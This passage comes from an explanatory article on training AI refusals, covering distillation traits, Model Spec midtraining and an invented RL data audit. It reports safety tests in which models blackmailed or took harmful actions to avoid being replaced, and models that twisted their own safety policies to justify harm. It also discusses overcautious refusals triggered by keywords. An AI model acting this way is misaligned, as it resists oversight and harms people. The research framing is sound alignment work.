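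The team considered seven explanations. Changing only the responses removed the traits, which counts against the explanation that pretraining had fixed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, which counts against subliminal learning, where a model passes on traits through unrelated text to a student with the same initial weights. Two explanations remain plausible. Mild versions of the habit may survive elsewhere in the data, or the model may infer from the remaining responses what kind of assistant would write them. In both cases, deletion leaves the model with no example of what to do instead.

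In one experiment, the team used Gemini's responses for only 89 prompts from a safety dataset, all of which Gemini or Olmo's teacher had refused, and Olmo's responses for the rest. Blackmail still increased, so refusal demonstrations may carry over traits of the teacher that are unrelated to refusing. This evidence is weak because the blackmail scores were noisy and nearly every change to the data affected them.

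None of these experiments included RL or targeted bad refusal reasoning. But a team that finds traces in which the model reacts to the word "steal" has good reason to rewrite them with sound reasoning about the same prompts, and to check the trained model instead of assuming the filter worked.

### Teaching the reasons behind the demonstrations

The effect of a demonstration also depends on what the model learned before it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a project from Anthropic and its fellows programme, used midtraining to shape that earlier learning. The model is trained on synthetic documents about its Model Spec, which describes how its developer wants it to behave and why.

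Their simplest experiment used preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One set of documents attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and another to a liking for American culture. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred affordable art and transport, while the second became more pro-American in its political opinions. The conversations fitted both explanations, and the earlier documents determined which one each copy generalised from.

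Refusal demonstrations can be ambiguous in the same way. A refusal to help with theft could reflect a rule about the word "steal", concern for the victim or a habit of refusing anything unusual. Documents explaining the concern for victims might lead the model to generalise from that concern, although Li and colleagues did not test ordinary refusals.

The safety test placed models in simulated companies where they could prevent their own replacement by taking harmful actions. Combining the documents with fine-tuning reduced harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces alone, in the style of deliberative alignment, reduced it to 48% and 14%. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach similar results.

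The content of the documents mattered too. When they listed rules without explanations, Qwen2.5-32B twisted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. This behavior resembles the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach found. Adding more detailed rules reduced the rate to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

The documents' advantage may not last through heavy training. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning on many more reasoning traces eventually worked as well without the documents as with them. OpenAI's midtraining study gives a similar reason for caution, although its documents described good behaviour rather than explaining a spec.

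Midtraining also makes it harder to tell whether RL discovered new reasoning. A model could apply a principle from the midtraining documents in a way that no demonstration shows, and researchers might credit RL with inventing the reasoning. Anyone running the demonstration test should therefore search those documents as well as the SFT data.

### A worked data audit

A team can make these choices together when it audits its data before RL. In an invented example, a team has 1,000 warm-start demonstrations and 2,000 RL prompts, divided equally among four kinds. It plans three passes with eight rollouts per prompt and a pass-or-fail reward for the right decision.

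People label 200 demonstration traces by strategy, and the team checks a language-model grader against their labels before using it on the rest. The grader finds 800 traces that cite a rule, 300 that offer a safe alternative and 250 that infer the user's intent. Some traces do more than one of these. No trace compares a harmful reading of the request with a harmless one.

**Sample the warm-started model.** The team draws 64 responses to each of 500 RL prompts, for 32,000 in all. It scores every decision and labels every trace. For simplicity, assume that prompts of the same kind all have the same success rate:

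| Kind of prompt | Right decision | Tied groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 99% | 92% |
| Harmful but disguised | 60% | 2% |
| Harm must be inferred | 2% | 85% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking | 85% | 27% |

About 48% of groups would be informative. Openly harmful prompts are too easy to teach the model much, and prompts whose harm must be inferred are too hard. With real data, the team should apply the formula to each prompt and average the results. If the 60% success rate came from some prompts the model always gets right and others it always gets wrong, every group would be tied.

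Checking for missing strategies can help in choosing supervised data. For example, no sampled trace compares two readings. At 95% confidence, the true rate of this strategy could still be as high as about 0.009%, which would produce four or five examples in the planned 48,000 rollouts. RL would then have few examples to reinforce.

The team then tells the model to consider both a harmful and a harmless reading, without revealing which is right. If, say, 20% of the responses do this well, the model has the strategy but doesn't use it unprompted. The team can then collect the sound traces and remove the instruction from the prompts, as in ThinkSafe. If the instruction fails, the team needs traces from people or a stronger model. Work on teacher-guided curricula in mathematics suggests that a few dozen well-chosen problems can be enough to start RL.

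**Amend the data.** The team makes five changes, with evidence of varying relevance:

| Change | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Add 100 traces that compare readings, several per prompt | Mathematics |
| Divide them equally between harmful and harmless prompts, including some with inferred harm | Safety tests that exposed the gap, but not this remedy |
| Rewrite 60 traces that recognise harm and then waver | Safety SFT for the problem, Gemini's other traits for replacing instead of deleting |
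| Choose the SFT checkpoint by informative groups and strategies as well as accuracy | Code and image questions, with some support from TARS |
| Cut openly harmful RL prompts from 500 to 100 | The arithmetic of ties |

The team keeps 100 openly harmful prompts to catch any loss of basic refusals. It raises the number of disguised prompts to 700 and the other two kinds to 600 each.

Suppose that, when sampled again, the new warm-start makes the right decision on 25% of prompts with inferred harm, while the other rates stay the same. Only 10% of the groups for those prompts would then be tied, and the informative share of the whole run would rise from 48% to 84%.

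That share is not a goal in itself, since a model that decided at random would score even higher. The team should also use the result from Abdulsalam and colleagues to check which reasoning the reward will favour. If comparing readings appears in 60% of right decisions on these prompts and 20% of wrong ones, the difference is positive and RL should make it more common. If it appears equally often in both, the reward does not favour it, and the team needs harder prompts or a reward for the reasoning itself.

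As a control, the team trains a second model in which ordinary single-reading traces for the same prompts replace the 100 new ones, then gives both models the same RL. If only the first model compares readings afterwards, the demonstrations were necessary in this run. If both do, RL could bring out the strategy without them. Even then, RL would have led the model to use an existing ability in a new way rather than discover one, because the starting model could already compare readings when asked.
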